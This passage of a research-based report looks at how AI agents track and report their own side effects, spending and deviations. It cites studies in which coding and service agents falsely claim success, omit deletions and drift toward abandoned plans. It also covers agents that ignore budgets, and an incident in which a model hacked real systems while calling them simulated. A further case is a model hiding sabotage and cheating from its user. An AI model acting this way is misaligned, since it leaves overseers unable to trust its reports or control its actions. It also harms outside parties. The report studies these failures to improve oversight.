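Even one agent's effects may share no quantity that a ledger could usefully add up. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Mass is easy to add up, but it isn't what people care about. A larger penalty wouldn't help, since it would only shut the plant down.

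Khurdi's study shows the opposite problem. It assigns a severity to each type of change and scores a run by its most severe change, regardless of how many changes the agent made. One run in which an agent wrongly reassigned 189 customer cases still scored "low", because a single reassignment counts as low. Khurdi chose not to include the number of changes in the score because there was no defensible way to weigh it against the kind of change.

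An owner could assign a dollar value to each kind of effect, but those values would determine the result. If a missing listing counts as $20 and an unwanted e-mail as 10 cents, the 15 listings cost $300 and the 1,200 e-mails cost $120. If an e-mail counts as $1 instead, the e-mails cost $1,200, four times as much as the listings. The owner should at least set the values before the work begins, because an agent that chose them afterwards could pick ones that made its impact look better.

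The safer option is to keep separate totals:

| Effect | Gross | Reversed | Net | What the numbers leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $169 | $0 | $169 | Whether the services were worth the price |
| Listings deleted | 60 | 45 | 15 | How long each was missing, and whether a backup still exists |
| E-mails to customers | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | Complaints and lost customers |

Even within one row, harm may not grow in proportion to the count. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's simulations use a penalty that levels off, because an eleventh robot hardly worsens a blocked corridor. The 1,200 e-mails could be much worse if 12 customers received 100 each than if 1,200 customers received one each.

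### Deviations need a stated scope

Counting an agent's deviations requires knowing its limits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this on 201 office tasks involving e-mail, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers list the changes that the user has authorised. They then count any other change the agent made as a violation, except for minor bookkeeping such as marking an answered e-mail as read.

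In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint about a software fault that already has an open ticket in the system. Four of the eleven models tested replied to the client and then commented on the ticket, which the user had not asked them to do. Some managers would welcome the comment, but it is a violation under the study's rules.

The eleven models, which are older than the strongest ones now available, made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. For the same runs, the rate falls to 13.3% if an agent may do anything to an item it already has permission to change, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count. People also disagreed about what was authorised, with three volunteers reaching no clear majority on 28 of the 106 changes they judged.

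The scope also has to define what counts as one deviation. If the shop's owner had ruled out e-mails to customers, the agent's mailing could count as one deviation, because the agent made one wrong decision, or as 1,200, because it sent that many messages. Reporting only "one deviation" could be accurate and still mislead the owner. It would be clearer to quote the limit from the scope record ("do not e-mail customers") and give the number of messages sent.

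If the scope doesn't mention e-mails, the agent can't tell from the count whether they were allowed. It should list the 1,200 messages as a side effect and ask the owner.

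## Do agents know what they are spending?

At the end of day two, the shop's agent and its sub-agent have spent $133 of the $150 the owner allowed. To stay under the cap, the agent has to tally what it has spent, forecast what the rest of the job will cost, and act on those figures, for example by asking the owner before buying anything else. These are separate abilities. An agent could know that it has $17 left but not that the last translation will cost $36, or it could know both and buy the translation anyway.

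Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish two kinds of budget. An internal budget limits the computation the model itself uses, mainly tokens. An external budget limits what the agent's actions use up in the world, such as money, time or stock. In both cases, if Cₖ is the total spent by turn k and C_T is the total at the end of the run, the amount still to come is:

Rₖ = C_T − Cₖ

To keep a tally, an agent has to know what it has already spent (Cₖ), which no later action can change, but to forecast, it has to estimate what it has yet to spend (Rₖ), which depends partly on what it does next. An external budget can cover several resources, each with its own total and cap, so a warehouse manager with money to spare can still run out of space.

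### Tallying

An agent can tally the money it spends if every tool returns a price, because it only has to add up the prices in its history. Tokens are harder to tally. The company that serves the model counts them and sends the count to the harness with each reply, so the count reaches the model only if the harness copies it into the model's next input.

An agent also can't estimate its token use from the length of what it writes. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with the coding agent Claude Code, which used about 993 million tokens. The models wrote only 0.4% of them. Almost 95% were cached reads, meaning stored earlier text that the model used again at each call. A tally therefore needs a rule for whether to count re-read text. Vartziotis and colleagues count it every time, while Lin and colleagues count only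 new tokens.

Software can get the total wrong too. In the engineer's records, the main session's log included only the last internal call of each sub-agent, which understated the sub-agents' token use by a factor of ten. Vartziotis and colleagues found the rest in the sub-agents' own transcripts, where 106 delegated tasks contained 1,334 calls. The main log also repeated a reply's token counts for each content block in the reply, so adding up the lines would count some calls several times.

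The budgeting experiments described below do not show whether an agent can keep an accurate total by itself, because the researchers either gave the agent the total or asked only about future costs.

### Forecasting before the work starts

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with tests that check each repair. The models could inspect the code before answering. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate its use.

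Token use is hard to predict partly because it can vary widely between runs of the same task. The longest run of a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' ratings of difficulty also predicted token use only weakly. Even a very good forecaster could not give a precise figure from the task description alone.

The way tokens accumulate may help explain why the predictions were too low. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *TokenCast* that if one part of a run adds g tokens to the history and n calls follow, those calls together read n × g extra tokens. An agent that opens a 2,000-token file with 30 calls left adds 60,000 tokens to the total. If it counts the file only once, its forecast will be far too low.

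### Forecasting during the work

An agent can correct a poor first estimate as it learns more about the task. To test this, Lin and colleagues recorded GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B working without a budget limit. All five models are older than the strongest now available. They then replayed each recording up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound, or answer "impossible" if it thought it could no longer finish within the budget. The researchers did this for every turn except the last, but used only a sample of turns from the long coding runs.

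| Environment | Task | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions by searching for documents | 3,500 tokens |
| SWE-bench | Repair faults in real software | A token limit based on the median run |
| Warehouse | Manage a simulated electronics business, using real sales data | Separate limits on cost, time and storage |

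For runs that eventually succeeded, the score for an estimate at turn k was:

Sₖ = 1[Lₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ Hₖ] · max(0, 1 − (Hₖ − Lₖ)/Rₖ)

Lₖ and Hₖ are the lower and upper bounds. The first factor is 1 if the true remaining amount Rₖ lies between them and 0 otherwise. The second factor is larger for narrower ranges. If the agent still needs 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8 and a range of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2. A range of 400 to 900 scores 0 because it misses the true amount. An answer of "impossible" also scores 0.

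Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at estimating the resources they would use. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.2 ranked fourth at repairing faults but first at estimating the resources the repairs would use. Lin and colleagues reported an overall correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimation. This figure calls for some caution because the paper applies it to the accuracy of the ranges in one passage and to judgements of whether the task was still possible in another.

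In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and the weaker models were more optimistic. The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. On Search-R1, three of the five models did not flag any of their 137 failed runs.

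These warnings could still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped at the first "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings varied widely between environments. GPT-5.2, which had the largest overall saving, would have saved 91% on Warehouse, 20% on SWE-bench and nothing on Search-R1. Warehouse has no natural point of failure, so the researchers made half of the cases failures by pairing recorded runs with targets or limits that the runs did not meet. A business whose tasks fail less often, or less obviously, should expect a different result.

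Training improved some of these abilities more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simpler Sokoban puzzles. Training on examples with correct answers raised its accuracy in judging whether a puzzle was still possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after the examples and a further stage of reinforcement learning. The paper describes 47% as a cap, but it depends on the ranges' width. Versions trained to give much wider ranges covered the true figure about 90% of the time or more, though the midpoints were typically off by about 170%. A model trained on Warehouse costs reached 78.5%. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, and in two such runs the model learned to answer "impossible" every time.

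Each prompt in these tests told the model how many tokens it had used in each turn so far or, in Warehouse, how much of each resource it had used in total, so the study measures how well models forecast from a correct tally. An agent that had to keep its own tally could make mistakes in it that add to the errors in its forecast. Lin and colleagues also asked for the estimates separately from the work, because estimating uses tokens. They therefore did not test whether agents can forecast well while doing the task.

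### Can software forecast better?

A harness can make a crude forecast by assuming that spending will continue at its average rate. Lin and colleagues compared the models with this method on Warehouse. The models were usually better at predicting storage use, but the crude forecast was often about as good at predicting spending. In the catalogue example, it would have predicted a three-day total of $186 after day one and $199.50 after day two. Both are higher than the actual $169, but the owner could have seen from either that the job was heading past $150.

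Ouyang and colleagues trained a small program on records of earlier runs to forecast token use. They compared it with agents' own predictions, among other methods, using 11,712 runs by six models. Before a task began, the program had little advantage. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, its average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent. As results came in during the task, the program's error fell to 80,000 tokens and the agent's to 126,000.

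The agents were also too confident. They were asked for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time, but the ranges they gave before the task contained it 53% of the time, and those they gave during the task 77%. The program's ranges did so 82% and 91% of the time, partly because they were wider. It also needed no further calls to a language model.

The program needs relevant records to outperform the agents. On a type of task it had not seen before, its errors during the run were 47% larger than the agents' own. After it learned from 20 tasks of that type, its errors were 15% smaller than theirs. An agent's own forecast may therefore be better for an unusual job, while a company that runs the same kind of job every week could rely on software.

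### Acting on the figures

The most discouraging evidence on whether agents act on a budget comes from *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*, a 2026 article by Ramp Labs. The article concludes that spending control belongs outside the agent. That conclusion suits the company, which sells spend-management software, but the experiments are worth considering on their merits.

Ramp Labs had GPT-5.4 fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified with an initial budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a live count of the tokens used and remaining, and a warning that the task would fail if the agent ran over. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, the agents never mentioned the budget. Telling them that spending more would lower their grade made no difference. Ramp Labs then added a tool for requesting more budget, but the agents never called it in more than 5,000 turns.

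An agent could respond to a counter without mentioning it, so its behaviour matters more than what it says about the counter. Ramp Labs reports that success rates, average spending and the number of turns did not change meaningfully either, though the article does not give those figures.

The researchers next forced the agent to choose between extending its budget and stopping. The agent chose an extension 97% of the time when the prompt made it the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the options neutrally. An agent that considered only the state of its work would not have been so sensitive to the wording. The article does not include the number of extensions that led to a successful repair, so even 79% may not be too high.

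Ramp Labs then gave the decision to a second model, the controller, which received the task and a summary of the work but not the first agent's opinion of its progress. The controller scored 1 for approving a run that would succeed, 0 for approving one that would fail, and ½ for refusing. Approval therefore had the higher expected score only when the chance of success was above ½. Half of the 100 test runs would have succeeded with more budget.

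With no advice, the six controllers made the right decision 49% to 67% of the time, so most were close to guessing. The article describes four of them as approving almost every time, but its accuracy figures imply that those four approved 53% to 59% of the time. When given the true odds for each task, all six made the right decision every time. They could do the arithmetic but struggled to estimate the odds from the state of the work.

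The controllers were also easy to sway. Ramp Labs added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was always right in one test and always wrong in another:

| Controller | Correct with no advice | Correct with wrong advice | Correct with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 18% | 98% |
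| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 34% | 90% |

A warning that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. In a self-account, an agent's claim that it is nearly finished could have the same effect as a colleague's advice. If a controller reads the account before deciding whether to release more money, the decision may no longer be independent of the agent asking to continue. Ramp Labs did not test this directly, but its findings suggest that a controller should see the measured spending and the state of the work before the agent's opinion of either.

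### Why some budget displays work

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a similar display helped. Their Budget Tracker shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. They tested it mainly on web searches. With a limit of 10 calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the tracker answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly. Without the tracker, it needed a limit of 100 calls per tool to reach 12.6%, and each question cost more.

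Liu and colleagues later tested the tracker on SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple harness as Ramp Labs. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 36.8% of the faults without the tracker and 55.4% with it, though it made almost the same number of calls per task (46.0 and 45.7).

Unlike Ramp Labs' counter, Budget Tracker includes instructions on how to work differently as the budget shrinks. In the search version, the prompt tells the agent to try three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remains, and to make only one essential query when less than 10% is left. Ramp Labs' counter gave the amounts and the penalty for running over.

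The unit being counted may matter too. An agent knows that its next tool call will add one to the count, but it can't know how many tokens its next step will use. The two teams also tested different models. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which of them caused the difference in results. A useful test would add Liu and colleagues' instructions to Ramp Labs' token counter and change nothing else.

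Ramp Labs suggests another explanation: developers do not train models to be frugal. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used two small Qwen3.5 models in a harness that displayed the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before further training, the models often exceeded their budgets anyway. With a limit of 36 steps on a set of office and personal tasks, the larger model succeeded within the limit 37% of the time and the smaller one 19%. Training that rewarded only task success still left them poor at keeping to a budget.

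Training that penalized overspending worked much better. In the simplest version, a run that exceeded its budget earned no reward, even if it completed the task. The trained agents adapted to the step limit they were given. They made about 1.9 requests to other software per step when they had 10 steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The improvement carried over to limits they had not trained on and to a new set of tasks.

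When Lamb and colleagues gave every overspent run a reward of −1, the agents generally kept to their budgets best but gave up some successes. Their rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points when overspent runs got no reward. The agents learned to use a running total but did not learn to keep one, because the harness did the counting throughout.

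Even with a correct total, an agent has to decide whether further spending is worthwhile. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested this with web searches. On one set of factual questions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 without searching and 0.86 when made to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the questions and still scored 0.85. Searching on the right 39%, identified in hindsight, would have given a score of 0.94. The model searched slightly less often than was ideal, but frequently on the wrong questions.

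For six other models, Wu and colleagues trained small programs to predict from the model's internal activity whether it needed help. The programs' predictions were generally more accurate than the model's own answers. An owner should therefore be cautious when an agent's account of its own spending calls a purchase necessary, even if the amount is correct.

### What the agent should count

The harness should keep running totals of anything it can meter, including tokens, tool calls, time and every charge for which a tool returns a price. The totals have to include sub-agents' spending, and someone should occasionally check them against the bill, since software can miscount. The harness should also show the agent the totals and the amounts left, with instructions about what to do as a limit approaches, and enforce the cap if the agent ignores those instructions. Asking the agent to keep these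 totals itself would add a source of error without giving the principal any new information.

The agent should keep its own entries for costs that no meter has recorded yet. It may have agreed a price by e-mail, ordered work that the supplier will bill next month, or started a subscription that will renew after the job ends. It should also list the purchases it still expects to make and what each is for. Because agents often underestimate costs, the owner should treat the total of these expected purchases as a minimum. If that minimum exceeds the amount left, the harness can prompt the owner to decide what to do before the agent tries to buy anything.

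## How accurate are agents' reports on their own work?

Even when software tracks the spending, the shop's owner depends on the agent to report unbilled costs, side effects missing from the log and the assumptions behind its choices. Most evidence on whether agents report such things accurately comes from the messages they write when they finish a task. These messages are not running accounts of impact, and their recipients had not asked for a full list of effects. A false statement in one is therefore stronger evidence against trusting agents' accounts of their own impact than an omission is.

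Much of the data comes from programming, because some developers have agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used SWE-chat, a public collection of these sessions, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich in their study of plans and reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from another source. The three studies measure different things, but they all concern coding agents and use SWE-chat data, so they do not independently confirm one another.

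### False claims in coding agents' reports

Yang and colleagues drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random and took one suitable report from each session that had any. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. The team called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it went beyond what they established.

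Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The 37% is a share of reports, not of claims, and a report with one unfaithful claim could still be mostly right. In a later test, 409 of the reports yielded 2,356 claims that the researchers could settle, or nearly six per report. The true share of affected reports could be higher than 37%, because the researchers did not count a claim against a report if the evidence was missing. They describe the figure as a result for their sample, not an estimate for the whole of SWE-chat.

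To find out what agents get wrong, the study examined a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user had challenged the agent's report, and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
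| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a program prints no completion message in its trial mode, but the user had a trial run that printed one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a new fix was running, based on a check of the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users can easily spot a wrong count in a list they know, but are less likely to challenge a claim about a part of the system they never look at.

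The "Done" case concerned a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that awaits approval. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully and pushed the result. But the pull request was linked to a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch of the main copy. Recording this as "Done" in an account of impact would be wrong on two counts, because the change the user wanted had not reached the pull request and the project had a new branch that nobody had asked for.

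In the case of misattributed evidence, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but the result showed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new version had not yet started.

In both cases the agent had real evidence for something other than what it claimed. If the shop's agent reported that it had restored 45 listings and that the database passed a check, the owner would need to know which database it had checked, and when.

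In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, correcting such a report took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded work. A tenth of the cases took more than half an hour.

### What the reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in 5,115 sessions. If L is the log and R is the report, omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

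Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim c ∈ R matches a}| / |L|

The average omission rate was 0.906, so the reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the actions. Much of this is due to the formula, which matches each claim to at most one action. A claim such as "I edited twelve files" would count as a mention of only one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so even if all four claims matched different actions, the omission rate would be 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93.

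The figure therefore mainly shows that the reports are short. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report was only a weak sign of trouble.

An account of impact can omit most file reads and searches, but it should include every deletion. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A report could mention 99% of an agent's actions and still omit the only one that destroyed anything. The omission rate among those 1,148 actions would therefore be a more useful measure of self-accounts than the rate among all actions.

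Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. LCS(R, X) is the length of the longest series of types that appears in the same order in the report and in another sequence X. They divided this by the length of the report to measure how well the report fits X, then compared its fit with the plan and with the log:

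C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

The repair index (Rep) is the report's fit with the plan minus its fit with the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests. If it reports all three steps, the report matches the plan fully, but only two of the three steps are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than the work.

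Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report resembled the abandoned plan more than the work the agent had done.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the index can't be positive. The highest possible index rises as the log departs from the plan. But the formula doesn't require a report to follow an abandoned plan, so the positive values where the log departs most from the plan do suggest some drift. The measure is also coarse, since one claim out of four can change it considerably.

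Individual cases show what such drift could look like. One agent reported "All tests pass", but its log shows that it had only run text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had created a pull request, but it had only inspected an earlier automated run and read some files.

A language model in the same study judged that the log did not support 35.3% of the claims in the reports. This does not support Yang and colleagues' 37.24%, because that figure is a share of reports, not claims, and because the model failed validation. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% as supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.

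### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. They used one language-model pass to find these episodes and another to discard those without enough evidence, which left 16,118 episodes from 20,574 sessions. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

In 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, typically by claiming success too early. This is not the rate across all sessions or reports, and it leaves out any false claim that the developer never noticed or quietly worked around.

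In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. Tang and colleagues describe agents reporting that they had met a developer's condition despite visible evidence that they had not. An agent that made the same error in a running account would record a deviation as compliance. If the shop's agent wrote "stayed within the $150 cap" after spending $169, the owner would be worse off than with no entry.

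Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell over that period, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. The growing share may also come partly from an increase in the proportion of command-line sessions in later months, since misreporting was more common among episodes from command-line tools (26.66%) than among those from code editors (20.36%). Within each group, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

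Agents rarely corrected themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a resolution visible in the log, the agent fixed the problem without prompting in 2.99% and only after the developer objected in 91.49%. An owner should therefore not assume that an agent will go back and correct a wrong entry.

### Customer service and personal assistants

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A run fails if the database does not end up in the required state. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent claimed in its last message to have completed an action, such as issuing a refund. Advani identified these messages by word patterns such as "successfully", and human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels they checked.

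Of the 1,730 failed runs, 35.6% were false successes. In another 43.5%, the agent acknowledged that it had not finished, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Both models are older than the strongest ones now available. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned at length before answering, but its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have succeeded instead of checking whether it had.

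Someone who receives a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of all claims of success would be false in the airline and shop tasks, and 0.4% in the telephone company tasks.

False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telephone tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani warns that this was the only setting where the customer could do this and that it produced only 15 false successes, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

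A second test gave agents errands in personal apps for e-mail, payments, music and shopping. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so no one had to interpret their wording. They recorded success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure is weak evidence about current agents because it comes from much older models, including GPT-4o. It also excludes runs with no recorded status and all runs from two agent designs that always recorded success.

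In both tests, the tasks had a fixed answer and the agents worked in isolation. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues instead gave agents their own e-mail accounts, storage and control of a server in February 2026. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. The study shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the researchers were looking for failures.

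In one case, a researcher asked an agent to delete an e-mail that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for this, so after the researcher pressed it and approved a drastic solution, it wiped its local e-mail setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The wipe had also cut off the agent's access to e-mail, which the owner had to restore by hand.

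In another case, a researcher asked an agent to keep updating and checking a file. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, the agent correctly mentioned wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop, but it left the two programs running. Its report that the setup was complete was true, but it omitted that the programs would keep using resources.

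### Mistake or concealment?

An agent can give a wrong account by mistake, when it reports what the information in front of it appears to show. It can also conceal the right information from the reader. Better records would help with mistakes, but an agent that conceals information could leave the most important records out of its account.

Logs of ordinary work are rarely enough to determine whether an agent meant to mislead. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the misreporting episodes, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that drift towards the plan does not show intent. Some possible causes require no intention to mislead.

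### Lost context and assumed results

A long task can produce more text than a model can process at once. Harnesses often handle this by compaction, replacing older parts of the history with a summary. If the summary omits the deletion of 60 listings, the agent can't include it in its account unless it checks the log. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30% of all their episodes, including those without misreporting, to lost context. Their sessions had a median of three to five user messages, depending on the type of tool, so the problem could be more common in jobs that last for days.

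An agent can also discard information itself. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the lines containing the word "Checked". It saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". The program can print that line even when it finds errors, and the agent had filtered out the output that could have shown them. A later check did find an error.

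An agent may fill gaps in its record with what it had intended to do, which would make its report drift towards the plan. An agent that had planned to restore all 60 listings might report 60 after restoring 45. Similarly, an agent can overstate its success if it completes a step that usually leads to a result and reports the result. One coding agent tested a plug-in with a simulated version of the program it belonged to and assured the user that the plug-in would start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

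### Leniency towards one's own work

A model can also judge its own actions too kindly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated the same actions under different conditions. In the baseline condition, a model saw an action, such as a code change, in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the other conditions, the action appeared as the model's own output, either in the same reply as the rating or in an earlier one.

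Khullar and colleagues compared models' ratings of repairs to real software faults with test results. In the baseline condition, the model rated a randomly chosen correct repair above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. When a model rated repairs it had just written, this fell to 89% if it gave the rating in the same reply and 92% if it gave it in a later one. The bias mainly raised the ratings of faulty repairs, which are the ones an agent most needs to identify to give an honest account of its work.

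The effect could be much larger in individual cases. In one experiment, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code they had written after following malicious instructions hidden in the files. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

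Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

An agent that reports on its work in the same conversation where it did the work meets the conditions under which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. Their tasks were simple and involved few turns, so the size of the effect over a three-day job is unknown. A principal could reduce the risk by starting a new conversation with the same model, giving it the log and the agreed limits, and asking it to list any deviations.

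### False beliefs about the setting

An agent may record its actions correctly but misjudge what they affect. Anthropic investigated several examples in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, Claude models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems unrelated to the exercises.

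In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its access credentials, and the model used these to enter a real company's database. Throughout the incident, the model generally described the internet around it as a simulation in its written reasoning.

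If Mythos 5 had kept a running account of its impact, it might have listed the upload, the 15 installations and the database access correctly, but described them all as part of the exercise. It could then have reported zero harm to outsiders without hiding any of its actions.

When Anthropic showed the result of each tool call separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement after only about one in 100 of its actions. It treated even the security scanners that installed its package as scripted parts of the exercise.

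Two other models made different mistakes. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, so any account it gave would have misdescribed the victims. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, partly because the company's name resembled the fictional target's. Its account could have described the victims correctly but left out the deviation.

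In its initial report on July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that these statements did not justify such strong claims about the models' beliefs.

Further tests made it less likely that a simple mistake fully explains Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic paused copies of the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Up to about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible effect soon after the model had committed to uploading the package, but only about 15% did by action 250. The share also jumped from near zero to about 40% after one compaction, so the same agent could have given very different accounts depending on when it was asked.

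The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% under ordinary questioning). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Other findings make deliberate deceit less likely. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide its actions and no evidence that it was explicitly aware its reasoning was misleading. When a tool result showed unambiguously that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original way of uploading the package, although in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated alternative. Readings of the model's internal activity sometimes suggested unstated doubt, but Anthropic considers them inconclusive.

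Anthropic describes the problem as biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because new evidence may not correct it, but it is different from knowingly hiding something. OpenAI's rule that a model must treat its side effects as real unless told otherwise would not have been enough here, because the instructions said there was no internet access. It would be safer for the agent to record the address of every system it touched and let someone else judge whether the system was real.

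### Evidence of deliberate misreporting

The clearest sign of concealment would be if a model described its conduct one way in its private reasoning and another way to the user. Some of the evidence comes from developers' system cards, which describe a model's behaviour in tests and early use.

Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out cheating in its summaries for users, while identifying the same conduct as cheating in its reasoning. In 76% of test runs in which the model carried on with an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. This figure doesn't measure how often the model omits misconduct in ordinary work. The results show that a model can recognize its own misconduct and still leave it out of its report.

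Forkast also describes a case from OpenAI's system card in which the model edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. A reader with only the draft could not have distinguished this from an honest error.

Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5's internal use found no attempts to evade oversight, but did find a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently when it was in fact unsure. In a running account, this could turn "the supplier will probably refund the $36" into "the supplier will refund the $36". The entry would leave out the uncertainty that the owner needs to know about to decide whether to check, even though it hid no action.

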